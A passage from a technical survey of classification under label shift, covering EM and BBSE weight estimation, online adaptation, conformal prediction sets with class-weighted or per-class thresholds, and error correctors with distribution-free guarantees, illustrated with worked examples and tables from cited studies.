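However, EM assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. Suppose half the source cases are positive, and a classifier is right 80% of the time in each class but always reports 90% confidence. If positives rise to 80% of cases, the classifier flags 68% of all cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). EM then estimates that 72.5% of cases are positive, because a classifier that was right 90% of the time would flag 68% of cases at that frequency. More data does not remove this error. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) analyse an example of this kind in *A Unified View of Label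 Shift Estimation* and find that the error is proportional to both the shift and the miscalibration. They also prove that EM's estimate converges to the true weights if the probabilities are calibrated and the confusion matrix built from them is invertible. Calibrated here means that among all cases that receive the same list of class probabilities, the classes occur with exactly those frequencies, which is hard to achieve when there are many classes.

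Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate first, on held-out source data. Temperature scaling, which failed in the tests on medical images, also worked poorly here. Adding a separate constant for each class, which they call bias-corrected temperature scaling, worked much better. They also set the source frequencies in step 1 to the average calibrated prediction on held-out source data rather than to the observed class counts. Otherwise, a systematic bias in the predictions can make EM estimate a shift when there has been none.

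For a strong simulated shift on CIFAR-10, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled cases, the median squared errors in the weights were as follows, in units of 0.0001:

| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 80 | 69 | 2 |
| BBSE, from probabilities | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| RLLS, from probabilities | 9 | 9 | 9 |

EM was therefore the worst of the three without proper calibration and the best with it. This pattern is common in their results but not universal. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RLLS did slightly better than calibrated EM when the shift was mild and samples were large. On eye images graded for diabetic damage, with the healthy share cut from 73% to 50%, EM was best even without calibration. Calibration can also improve accuracy much less than it improves the weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adapting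 the predictions raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points without calibration and by about 5.8 with it. For computing an error bound, the weights matter more than accuracy because they enter the bound directly.

Garg and colleagues traced EM's advantage to the information that BBSE discards when it reduces the outputs to a confusion matrix. When they gave EM only that reduced information, the two methods performed about equally. With finer calibration, EM's mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of BBSE's, depending on the shift. The two methods remain the standard approaches. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) presents BBSE and calibrated maximum likelihood as its two background families of methods. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark in which the label shift assumption holds only approximately, uses RLLS as its default estimator.

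All of these methods leave some estimation error that later steps need to allow for. For example, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that prediction sets keep their exact coverage when the weights are known but only approach it when the weights are estimated.

### Frequencies that keep moving

So far we have assumed that q(y) changes once and then stays fixed. If it keeps changing, the operator can apply BBSE to the most recent m cases. Lipton and colleagues point out that a long window averages out the noise but lags behind. Suppose the share of positives is near 20% and rises by one percentage point every 1,000 cases. With a window of 100 cases, the estimate has almost no lag but a standard deviation of 4.5 points. With 10,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to half a point but the estimate lags by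 5 points. The best compromise is about 1,600 cases, with a typical error of 1.4 points. To find this window size, the operator would have to know how fast the frequencies are changing, which is what they are trying to estimate.

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) updates the correction after every case, which is possible because a single unlabelled case gives an unbiased estimate of the current frequencies. For the detector, a flagged case gives an estimate of (1 − f)/(s − f), or 111% positive, and an unflagged one gives −f/(s − f), or −2.3%. Neither figure is a possible frequency, but over many cases the estimates average out to the true one. Since the error rate is linear in the frequencies, these estimates also give an unbiased estimate of any candidate correction's error rate, without any labels. The algorithm shifts its correction a little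 each time in the direction that would have lowered the estimated error. A simpler version uses the average of all past estimates.

Wu and colleagues measure the algorithm's regret, which is how much worse it did than the best single correction chosen in hindsight and kept throughout. They show that after T cases the expected gap in the average error rate is at most L√(2/T), where L depends on the confusion matrix and grows as the classifier gets worse. With L = 1 and 10,000 cases, the gap is at most 1.4 percentage points. The proof also assumes that the error rate is a convex function of the correction, which they found to be roughly true in their experiments but did not prove.

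A fixed comparator may be easy to match. Influenza and hay fever share symptoms, but influenza is common in winter and hay fever in summer. Suppose equal numbers of patients have the shared symptoms in each season, and 90% of them have the disease common in that season. Any fixed diagnosis is wrong for half of these patients over the year, while a doctor who follows the seasons is wrong for 10%. An algorithm could therefore have no regret against the best fixed diagnosis and still be wrong for half of the patients.

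Later work therefore compares the algorithm with the best correction at each moment, and calls the gap dynamic regret. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) combines several online learners and bounds their total dynamic regret over T cases by a multiple of V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the class frequencies. A move from 10% to 60% positives adds 1 to V. The average regret per case is then at most a multiple of (V/T)^(1/3). Over 10,000 cases, this is about 0.05 times the unstated constant if V = 1, and 0.1 times the constant if V = 10. The algorithm therefore stays close to the best correction on average when V is small relative to T. A second version accepts hints about the coming shift and has a smaller bound when the hints are good.

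Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, use online regression to track the changing class frequencies. Their algorithms achieve the optimal rate of dynamic regret without needing an estimate of the drift in advance, which the window method could not do. In their experiments, accuracy often improved by 1 to 3%. Wu and colleagues had earlier tested their own algorithms on simulated shifts and on research papers whose subject mix changed over the years. Those algorithms matched or beat the best fixed correction.

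Regret bounds are weaker than the error guarantees in the previous sections. They guarantee only that the algorithm does nearly as well as a comparator, whose error rate may be 2% or 30%. The 2021 and 2022 bounds also hold only on average over possible runs, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* leaves high-probability bounds to future work. All of these regret bounds assume that p(x|y) never changes.

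### Mistaking a change within a class for a change in frequency

Suppose this assumption fails because a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate f from 2% to 5% and nobody notices, while the share of positives stays at 10%. The detector now flags 13.5% of cases, and the formula, still using f = 0.02, gives an estimate of about 13% positives. The next table compares this case with one in which the detector starts to miss more positives.

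| Change, with positives at 10% throughout | Flag rate | Estimated share of positives | Error rate implied by the estimate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| False-alarm rate rises from 2% to 5% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Share of positives caught falls from 90% to 60% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 2.5% | 5.8% |

In both cases the error rate about doubles, but the estimate suggests that it has barely changed. In the second case it even appears to fall. Acting on the estimate can make matters worse, because an operator who believes that positives have become more common will raise every score and so flag more cases when false alarms have already gone up. More unlabelled data would make the operator more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

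The flag rate cannot reveal the mistake, because any rate between f (2%) and s (90%) corresponds to some share of positives between 0 and 100% and so is consistent with label shift. Only a rate below 2% or above 90%, by more than sampling error, would contradict the assumption. With more classes, the linear system still has as many unknowns as equations, so the observed rates are consistent with label shift whenever the solution contains no negative frequencies.

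The label shift assumption can be partly checked if the detector separates the cases it flags into high and moderate scores. Suppose that in the source data, 70% of positives get a high score and 20% a moderate one, against 0.5% and 1.5% of negatives. If the scanner's extra false alarms all have moderate scores, 10,000 deployment cases will include about 745 high scores and 605 moderate ones. Label shift with about 13% positives would predict 958 and 392. No share of positives fits both observed counts, so something other than the class frequencies must have changed. Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this check, which re-weights the source inputs by ŵ and tests whether they resemble the deployment inputs.

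The check can reject label shift but never confirm it. If about 3.4% of negatives began to get the same scores as positives, the counts would exactly match a positive share of 13%. No statistic computed from the scores could then distinguish this change from label shift, and some changes can't be detected from unlabelled data of any kind.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show that when label shift holds only approximately, the limit on how far the retrained classifier falls short of the best one grows by 2(1 + λ)d, where d is the average of |1 − p(x|y)/q(x|y)| over deployment cases. This extra term is therefore twice as large with a full correction (λ = 1) as with none. In the scanner example, d is at least 0.054, provided no kind of input has disappeared altogether, so the extra term with a full correction is at least 22 percentage points. A limit that loose is not reassuring, and d is unknown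 without deployment labels.

### Choosing which property to hold fixed

Every estimate from unlabelled data has to assume that some property of the source data is unchanged. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares two such properties. The first is the distribution of scores within each class, which is stable under label shift. The second is the calibration curve, which gives the share of positives among cases with a given score. If the curve is assumed stable, the operator estimates the share of positives by reading each case's probability off the old curve and averaging. For the detector at a flag rate of 20%, this gives 17.6%, which is the result of the first step of EM, whereas assuming label shift gives 20.5%.

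It is natural to assume a stable calibration curve when the input produces the class, as when a comment's words lead readers to find it toxic. But the curve can still change under covariate shift. Two kinds of comment may receive the same score even though one is toxic more often, and if their mix changes, so does the share of toxic comments at that score.

Wu and Resnick simulated data sets of 20,000 cases in which one property or the other was stable by construction, and estimated the new share of positives under each assumption:

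| Property that was really stable | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable scores within classes | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within classes | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within classes | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

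Even a weak classifier gives a good estimate under the right assumption. Under the wrong one, the error is tolerable with a strong classifier but severe with a weak one. Assuming stable scores within classes magnifies any change in the outputs, by a factor of 1/(s − f) in the simplest case, while assuming a stable curve damps it. With the poor detector (s = 0.6, f = 0.4), 10% positives in the source data and a flag rate of 44%, the estimated new share of positives is 20% under the first assumption and 10% under the second.

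The choice between the two assumptions also mattered in practice. Wu and Resnick estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They used Perspective, a public scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, and a little over 1,100 hand-labelled comments per platform from August 2021. The estimates under the two assumptions differed by far more than the sampling error. Towards the end of the year, they even differed on whether Reddit or Twitter had the higher share of toxic comments.

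When it is unclear what causes what, they propose running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. An unannounced update to Perspective in May 2022 happened to provide such a check. Estimates that assumed stable scores within classes dropped sharply that week, while those that assumed a stable calibration curve hardly moved, and a real change in people's behaviour that sudden is unlikely. However, the check is somewhat biased towards the calibration curve. Assuming a stable curve shrinks every estimated change, so two weak classifiers will both give estimates close to the old frequency, and therefore agree, even if the true frequency has changed. The check is also of little use when both assumptions are wrong. In the scanner example, the true frequency is 10%, but assuming a stable curve gives 12% and assuming label shift gives 13%.

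A few deployment labels are more informative. If positives had risen to 13%, about 87 of every 100 flagged cases would be true positives. With the new scanner and 10% positives, only about 67 would be, so 100 labelled flags would usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart. Missed positives take more labels to detect, because they are scattered among the unflagged cases. If the share of positives the detector catches had fallen to 60%, 300 labelled unflagged cases would contain about 13 positives, where the label-shift estimate predicts 2.

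## Prediction sets when class frequencies change

Like an overall error rate, the coverage of a prediction set is an average over classes. Label shift can therefore break a 90% guarantee even if the classifier behaves as before within each class. The two main repairs are weighting the calibration cases to match the new class frequencies and giving each class its own threshold.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

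The usual method for building prediction sets is split conformal prediction, which starts with a score for how badly a class fits a case. To compute this score, Podkopaev and Ramdas add up the probabilities of all classes that the classifier rates above the class being scored, then add a random fraction u of that class's own probability to prevent ties. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and u is 0.5, their scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95.

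The method then has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled data and keep the other n cases for calibration.
2. Compute the score of the true class for each calibration case.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to a whole number k. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new case, list every class whose score is at most τ.

With 500 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k is 451. If the 451st smallest score is 0.85, the set for the case above contains the first two classes.

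The set contains the true class exactly when the new case's score is among the lowest 451 of all 501 scores. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so this happens with probability 451/501, or just over 90%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A poor classifier produces larger sets, but coverage stays the same because the proof doesn't require a good classifier.

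### Why a new class mix changes coverage

A single threshold usually gives some classes higher coverage than others. Suppose it covers 95% of cases in a common class and 70% in a rarer, harder one. With an 80/20 mix, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the guaranteed level. With a 50/50 mix it is 82.5%, and with a 20/80 mix it is 75%.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found such gaps in a set of skin images with seven conditions. Overall coverage met its target, but ordinary moles had more coverage than promised and the other six conditions, including melanoma, had less. A clinic with a larger share of melanomas would therefore expect lower coverage. When the researchers resampled a set of tissue images to change the share of each class, coverage missed its target.

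Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that if the classifier separates the classes almost perfectly, every class has high coverage, so a change in class frequencies does little harm.

### Weighting the calibration cases

The first repair replaces the equal ranks in the proof with weighted ones. If nothing has shifted and we pool the calibration cases with the new case, without knowing which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under label shift, this probability is proportional to the importance weight w(y) of the case's class. A calibration case from a class that has become four times as common should therefore count four times.

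The new case's own class is unknown, so the method tries each candidate class y in turn. Its threshold τ(y) is the smallest t for which

(sum of w(Yᵢ) over calibration cases with score ≤ t) ≥ (1 − α) × (sum of all w(Yᵢ) + w(y)),

where Yᵢ is the true class of calibration case i. If no calibration score is high enough, τ(y) is 1, the maximum score, and class y goes into the set.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration cases belong to the common class and 20 to the rare one, and the mix moves to 50/50. Each common case then has a weight of 0.625 and each rare case 2.5, for a total of 100. The old threshold admits 76 common and 14 rare cases, with a combined weight of 82.5, matching the 82.5% coverage computed above. A higher threshold that admits 78 common and 17 rare cases raises the combined weight to 91.25. This is enough when the candidate label is the common class, which requires 90.6. The rare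 class requires 92.25, so it gets a slightly higher threshold.

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that if the true weights are known, these sets contain the true class of a new deployment case with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem assumes label shift but holds for any classifier and any number of calibration cases.

Large weights make coverage vary more from one calibration set to the next, although it still averages at least 90% over calibration sets. A rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw². By this rule, the 100 calibration cases are equivalent to 64 equally weighted ones after a move to 50/50, and only 31 after a move to 20/80. A very large weight can also make the prediction sets uninformative. If a class has only 2 of the 100 calibration cases and then rises to 30% of deployment cases, each case in it has a weight of 15. The candidate then accounts for 13% of the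 total weight, more than the 10% that the method may leave out, so every prediction set includes that class.

When operators estimate the weights from unlabelled data, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α only in the limit, as the amount of data used for estimation grows. It also requires that the estimator converges to the true weights and that the cumulative weight doesn't jump at exactly the 1 − α level. If it does jump there, a tiny error in the weights can move the threshold from one score to the next.

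With two classes, a wrong frequency estimate changes coverage by the error in the estimate multiplied by the gap between the two class coverages. Suppose the operator estimates that the rare class makes up 35% of cases and chooses a threshold that covers 96% of the common class and 79% of the rare one, for an expected coverage of 90%. If the rare class actually makes up 50% of cases, coverage is 87.5%, because the estimate is off by 15 points and the class coverages differ by 17 points.

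Podkopaev and Ramdas tested weighted prediction sets in a simulation with three overlapping classes. The class frequencies were 10%, 60% and 30% in the source data and 30%, 20% and 50% in deployment. Although the classifier was the best possible one for the source data, ordinary sets fell short of their target coverage over 1,000 repetitions. Weighted sets reached the target, both with the true weights and with weights estimated by BBSE, the confusion-matrix method.

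They also used a neural network to predict one of three quality grades for white wines from 11 measurements. They resampled the wines so that the lowest grade rose from 10% to 40% of the data and the highest fell from 50% to 10%. Coverage was again clearly too low without weights and close to the target with the true weights. It was slightly lower with estimated weights, and they attributed this to imperfections in the classifier and the weight estimates. They had only about 100 wines for calibration, equivalent to about 45 after weighting, but roughly 700 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled wines for estimating the weights.

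### One threshold per class

The second repair runs the original method separately for each class. It computes the threshold for class y only from calibration cases of class y, and the prediction set includes y if its score is at most that threshold. Under label shift, a new case of class y is exchangeable with those calibration cases, so coverage is at least 90% within every class and therefore for any mix of classes. This label-conditional guarantee needs no weights or unlabelled data, and it holds exactly for finite samples. Developers can also set different targets for different classes, such as 99% for melanoma and 90% for everything else.

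However, the method needs calibration cases in every class. With a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine cases gets the maximum threshold and appears in every set. With nine cases, the class's actual coverage has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across calibration sets, compared with 3 points with 99 cases. A problem with 100 classes would need 9,900 calibration cases to bring the standard deviation down to 3 points in every class.

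Label-conditional sets also tend to be larger when classes overlap. To raise the rare class's coverage from 70% to 90%, developers have to include its label in the sets for many more cases, including many that belong to the common class. Lowering the common class's coverage from 95% to 90% only partly offsets the increase in set size.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared set sizes in their three-class simulation. With about 350 calibration cases and an unchanged class mix, label-conditional sets were larger than ordinary ones. After the mix changed, label-conditional sets were about as large on average as sets that used the true weights. With about 100 calibration cases, they were larger again. The rarest class would then have had about ten cases, and fewer than nine in roughly a third of random draws.

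Podkopaev and Ramdas call weighting and separate thresholds for each class complementary. Separate thresholds seem the better choice when there are only a few classes and each has at least a hundred or so calibration cases, because they don't require an estimate of the new class frequencies. Weighting is more useful when there are many classes or some have few labelled cases.

### Coverage lost through estimated weights

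Two recent studies of drug-like molecules show how much coverage can fall when the weights are estimated. Both predict a numerical property rather than a class, so the prediction set is an interval around the predicted value. Under label shift, the distribution of the property changes but the mix of molecules at any given value stays the same. This can happen when chemists turn to molecules with unusual properties.

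Lee, Jadamba and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*, predicted solubility in water, using a data set of 9,982 compounds. They resampled the test compounds so that each tenfold drop in solubility made a compound about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn. To apply estimators designed for classes, they divided the solubility range into equal bins. Weighted intervals had higher average coverage than unweighted ones, but over 1,000 repetitions most still fell short of the 90% target:

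| Number of bins | BBSE | RLLS | Calibrated maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.5% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 15 | 84.5% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 85.9% | 89.2% |
| 100 | 78.2% | 84.3% | 85.8% |

Narrow bins probably make the weights harder to estimate, because each bin has fewer compounds and the model easily confuses neighbouring bins. With wide bins, the mix of compounds within a bin can change, and label shift then holds only approximately. The intervals with the best coverage in the table were also the widest, averaging 5.2 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale. At that width, the top of an interval is more than 100,000 times the bottom, which is too wide a range for many practical decisions.

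Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided bins in their next study, *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*. They treated the model's predictions for the unlabelled compounds as true values and estimated a smooth weight function from them. They compared three scores, all with the same weights. Coverage was 90.0% without a shift and between 88.0% and 88.4% at the strongest shift tested, which was as strong as in the first study. On a second data set, of how readily compounds dissolve in fat, coverage fell to between 88.4% and 89.2%.

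Coverage fell much further in some individual runs than it did on average. On the solubility data, the standard deviation of coverage across the 1,000 runs rose from about 1 point without a shift to about 4 points at the strongest shift. If coverage was roughly normally distributed across runs, about one in six had coverage below 84%. The paper's new score, which adjusts the predictions themselves for the shift, gave intervals 13% to 14% shorter than the other two scores did, with only slightly higher coverage.

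The group attributes the lost coverage to errors in the weights and does not claim exact finite-sample validity. A simulation with known weights in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) supports that explanation. Averaged over 300 runs on artificial regression data, coverage without weights fell to 83.9% at the strongest shift, while all three methods that used the true weights stayed at 90%. Choi left the new case's own weight out of the threshold. This shortcut makes the guarantee only asymptotic, but it made no visible difference with 2,000 calibration cases. The molecular studies also had about 2,000 calibration compounds, so a shortage of calibration data is unlikely to explain their lost coverage.

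### A guarantee that allows for uncertain weights

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that accounts for the uncertainty of the weights. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, coverage is at least 1 − ε. This is stricter than the usual guarantee of 90% coverage on average, under which the coverage from a particular calibration set is below 90% about half the time. Even without a shift, the stricter guarantee requires a higher threshold. With 500 calibration cases, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the threshold can leave out at most 38 of the calibration cases, compared with 49 under the usual guarantee.

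Under label shift, the method has three stages:

1. Compute an exact binomial confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix C and for the share of deployment cases that receive each predicted class. With K classes, this makes K² + K intervals.
2. Solve Cw = μ, the equation behind BBSE, by ordinary elimination, but with intervals instead of single numbers. At each subtraction or division, combine the limits so that the result contains every possible value. The output is an interval for each weight.
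3. Choose a threshold that is safe for any weights within those intervals.

The confidence intervals and the final threshold share the total failure probability δ equally, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

Suppose the developers of the 90%/2% detector have 10,000 labelled source cases, 10% of them positive, and 10,000 unlabelled deployment cases, of which the detector flags 20%. As before, the BBSE weights are 2.05 for positives and 0.88 for negatives. With δ = 5%, the interval method gives a range of about 1.7 to 2.4 for the positives' weight and about 0.85 to 0.92 for the negatives' weight. The threshold then has to work for any share of positives from about 17% to 24%.

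The guarantee holds for finite samples under the same assumptions as BBSE, provided that the lower limits of the matrix's diagonal entries also stay above zero throughout elimination, which divides by those entries. If the classifier is too weak on some class, or there is too little data, this requirement fails and the algorithm returns no usable set.

Si and colleagues tested the method on five data sets, resampled so that label shift held. They set δ to 0.05% and repeated each experiment 100 times. The larger shifts were as follows:

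| Data | Labelled source cases | Unlabelled deployment cases | Largest rise in one class's share | Promised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease survey | 42,000 | 42,000 | 6% to 36% | 90% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 27,000 | 19,997 | 10% to 40% | 90% |
| News articles, 4 topics | 26,000 | 12,800 | 8% to 63% | 95% |
| Photographs, 13 broad classes | 52,000 | 21,000 | 8% to 44% | 90% |
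| Chest X-rays, 6 findings | 67,200 | 35,200 | 5% to 45% | 70% |

The method met its guarantee on all five. Sets built without correcting for the shift did not, and neither did sets built by treating the estimated weights as exact. The weighted method of Podkopaev and Ramdas also failed this test, but it promises only average coverage, so the failure is weak evidence against it. A more conservative method also met the PAC guarantee, but its sets were usually larger. This size advantage disappeared when the frequency of one class of small photographs rose only from 10% to 18%, because the uncertainty in the weights was then large compared with the shift.

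These experiments used tens of thousands of labelled cases. With that many, developers could also apply the binomial rule to each class separately, with a failure probability of δ/K per class. This would give a PAC guarantee for every class mix without weights, though the prediction sets would probably be larger where classes overlap.

### Recalibrating with labels from the new setting

All of these repairs assume that p(x|y) is unchanged. If a new hospital uses different scanners or stains, the simplest remedy is to label cases there and compute a new threshold. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics and then applied them to images from two others. Coverage held on new images from the original clinics but not on those from the other two. After the group recalibrated on 1,000 images from those two clinics, coverage met its target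 again.

The result is encouraging, but it may overstate how well recalibration works for new patients. The images were small patches from only 50 slides across all five clinics, so the recalibration and test patches probably included tissue from the same slides. Patches from one slide are not independent, so 1,000 of them carry less information than images from 1,000 patients.

If cases are independent, fewer new labels can be enough. Average coverage is at least 90% with as few as nine. Coverage varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 100 labels and 1 point with 1,000. But the new threshold is valid only for that setting and only until the data change again. Mehrtens and colleagues say that collecting labels for every new setting could be a heavy burden, and that the labels might be more useful for improving the classifier.

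Restoring coverage does not necessarily make the sets useful. With the seven skin conditions reduced to benign and malignant, most sets at high coverage levels contained both labels, which does not help a doctor decide on treatment.

Trusting a prediction whenever the set contains a single class can also be misleading. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways a two-class system can reach 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of cases get a correct single answer, 10% get both classes and 10% get a wrong single answer, so one in nine single answers is wrong. In the second, 90% of cases get both classes and 10% get a wrong single answer, so every single answer is wrong. To control errors among single answers, they recommend a separate procedure that accepts only sufficiently confident predictions and bounds the error rate among them. On the tissue images, this procedure could guarantee higher accuracy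 with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

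## Error correctors that accept or reject a classifier's answers

Like the selective procedure that Mehrtens and colleagues recommend, an error corrector leaves an existing classifier unchanged and controls only which of its answers people act on. It is a small add-on that accepts or rejects each answer. A rejection amounts to an abstention, so the case goes to a person or another system.

### From fixing single mistakes to bounding future ones

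The idea comes largely from a group around the mathematicians Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) lists four requirements for an ideal corrector: it should be simple, leave the system's existing skills intact, learn in one step, and fix new mistakes without undoing earlier fixes. Their design uses a two-class classifier to identify situations with a high risk of error and applies a new decision rule to them.

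A corrector is an alternative to retraining the original system. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) argue in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* that retraining requires the full training data to preserve existing skills, takes a lot of computation for each error, and may introduce new errors. A corrector is also reversible because it leaves the original system unchanged.

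The early correctors relied on Fisher's linear discriminant, a weighted sum of a case's features, with weights chosen to push the averages of two groups far apart relative to the spread within each group. A plane can rarely separate one error from thousands of correct cases in three dimensions, but it nearly always can in hundreds of dimensions if the data are well behaved. *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for a lower bound on the chance of separation when features are bounded and independent. For 10,000 points drawn uniformly from a cube, the chance of separating a given point from all the others is at least 99.7% in 500 dimensions, but the formula gives no useful bound in 100 dimensions.

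*One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) reports that, in practical tests, correctors made of a single artificial neuron fixed more than ten independent mistakes without damaging the system's existing skills. But fixing known mistakes is easier than catching future ones, and the theory depended on assumptions that real data seldom meet. Gorban and colleagues conceded in 2018 that independent features are unrealistic and that concept drift is inevitable in operation. They extended the theorems to many more distributions, including some in which the cases are neither independent nor identically distributed. The 2021 work addresses data with many dense clusters, using several correctors at once.

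*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement of high dimension and every assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, it brings back the assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution, which drift violates. Its corrector does less than the earlier ones because it can reject an answer but has no rule for replacing it. It also needs dozens or hundreds of labelled errors instead of one.

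### The 2024 algorithm

Developers start with labelled cases that they used neither to train the classifier nor to choose the features that the corrector will see. The features can be, for example, the outputs of a hidden layer of a neural network. For each class j that the classifier can give as an answer, the developers then do the following:

1. Collect the cases for which the classifier answered j, and separate the correct answers from the errors.
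2. Choose a projection, a function that turns a case's features into one number. Ideally, correct answers get high numbers and errors get low ones.
3. Choose a threshold level Δ, such as 0.95, and set the threshold at the lowest value for which at least that share of the errors score at or below it.
4. Reject every future answer j that scores at or below the threshold, and accept the rest.

Suppose the classifier answered j for 500 labelled cases and was wrong on 100 of them. With Δ = 0.95, the threshold is the 95th lowest score among the errors. If 60 of the 400 correct answers also score at or below it, the corrector rejects 95% of these errors and 15% of the correct answers.

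Those percentages describe the cases that set the threshold. For new cases, the proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which also lets developers move a detector's threshold after testing. Let F(s) be the true share of scores at or below s, and F̂(s) the share in a sample of n independent draws. Then

P( the largest gap between F̂(s) and F(s) over all s exceeds ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

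*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) expresses the same result as a band around the observed curve. With 100 draws, there is a 95% probability that the true curve lies within 13.6 percentage points of the observed one at every s simultaneously. The corrector's threshold depends on the sampled errors, so the proof needs a bound that holds at all thresholds simultaneously.

The theorem gives two guarantees for each answer j. The rejection guarantee is

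P(reject | answer j, true class not j) ≥ ρ(Δ, M₋),

where M₋ is the number of labelled errors among the answers j, and

ρ(a, n) = max over ε of (a − ε)(1 − 2 exp(−2nε²)).

The factor a − ε is the lowest possible rejection rate if the observed curve is within ε of the true curve, and the other factor is a lower limit on the probability that it is. For Δ = 0.95 and 100 errors, the best choice of ε is about 0.15, so ρ is 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.78. With 1,000 errors, ρ is 0.89. Developers can calculate ρ from Δ and the number of errors before computing any scores.

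The acceptance guarantee is

P(accept | answer j, true class j) ≥ 1 − ψ(b, M₊),

where M₊ is the number of labelled correct answers, b is the share of them at or below the threshold, and ψ(b, n) is the smallest value of min(1, b + ε) + 2 exp(−2nε²) over all ε. In the example, b is 0.15 and M₊ is 400, so the corrector should accept at least 76% of correct answers. Since b comes from the sample, an unlucky draw can make this figure too high. The inequality is best read as a statement about the average over possible training sets.

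### A tighter guarantee from the same errors

The threshold rejected 95 errors out of 100, but its guaranteed rejection rate is only 78%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute the gap to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which they say can only be improved with extra information about the distribution. That is true of the inequality, which covers the whole distribution curve, but the rejection guarantee concerns only one point on the curve.

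The rank argument behind prediction sets gives a much better figure under the same assumptions. A new error scores at or below the 95th lowest of the 100 old ones with probability at least 95/101, or 94%. Like ρ, this figure is an average over possible training sets. The exact binomial bound gives a stricter guarantee, a rejection rate that 95% of training sets will reach. Even that is higher than ρ:

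| Labelled errors | Guarantee from ρ | Guarantee from ranks | Rate reached by 95% of training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.5% | 90.5% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 78.2% | 94.1% | 89.8% |
| 1,000 | 89.1% | 94.9% | 93.7% |

*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) includes a sharper version of the inequality, whose margin narrows where the curve is close to 0 or 1, as it is at a threshold level of 0.95. For a single threshold, though, ranks are simpler, and there seems to be little reason to use ρ.

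### What happens when class frequencies change

*Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), a journal article on the same correctors, states in its abstract that the bounds also apply under concept drift when the observed frequencies of separate classes vary. This is right for the acceptance guarantee under label shift. That guarantee concerns cases that truly belong to class j and receive the answer j. If p(x|y) is unchanged, the features of these cases have the same distribution as before, however common the class has become, so the corrector accepts the same share of them.

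With two classes, the rejection guarantee also holds. If the classifier wrongly answers "positive", the case must be negative, so these errors all come from one class and their scores keep the same distribution.

With three or more classes, errors that share an answer can come from several true classes. Write c(j|k) for the probability that the classifier answers j for a case of class k, and r(j,k) for the share of those errors that the corrector rejects. The rejection rate for answer j is then

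Σ q(k) c(j|k) r(j,k) / Σ q(k) c(j|k),

with both sums over all classes k other than j. Label shift leaves every c and r as it was, but the frequencies q(k) determine the mix of errors over which the formula averages.

Suppose the errors with answer j come from classes A and B, and the corrector rejects 95% of those from A and 60% of those from B. At a 90/10 mix, it rejects 91.5% of errors. If A becomes a third as common and B seven times as common, the mix becomes 30/70 and the rejection rate falls to 70.5%. Training on more source data, even a million errors, would not prevent this drop, because the resulting guarantee, however precise, would apply only to the 90/10 mix.

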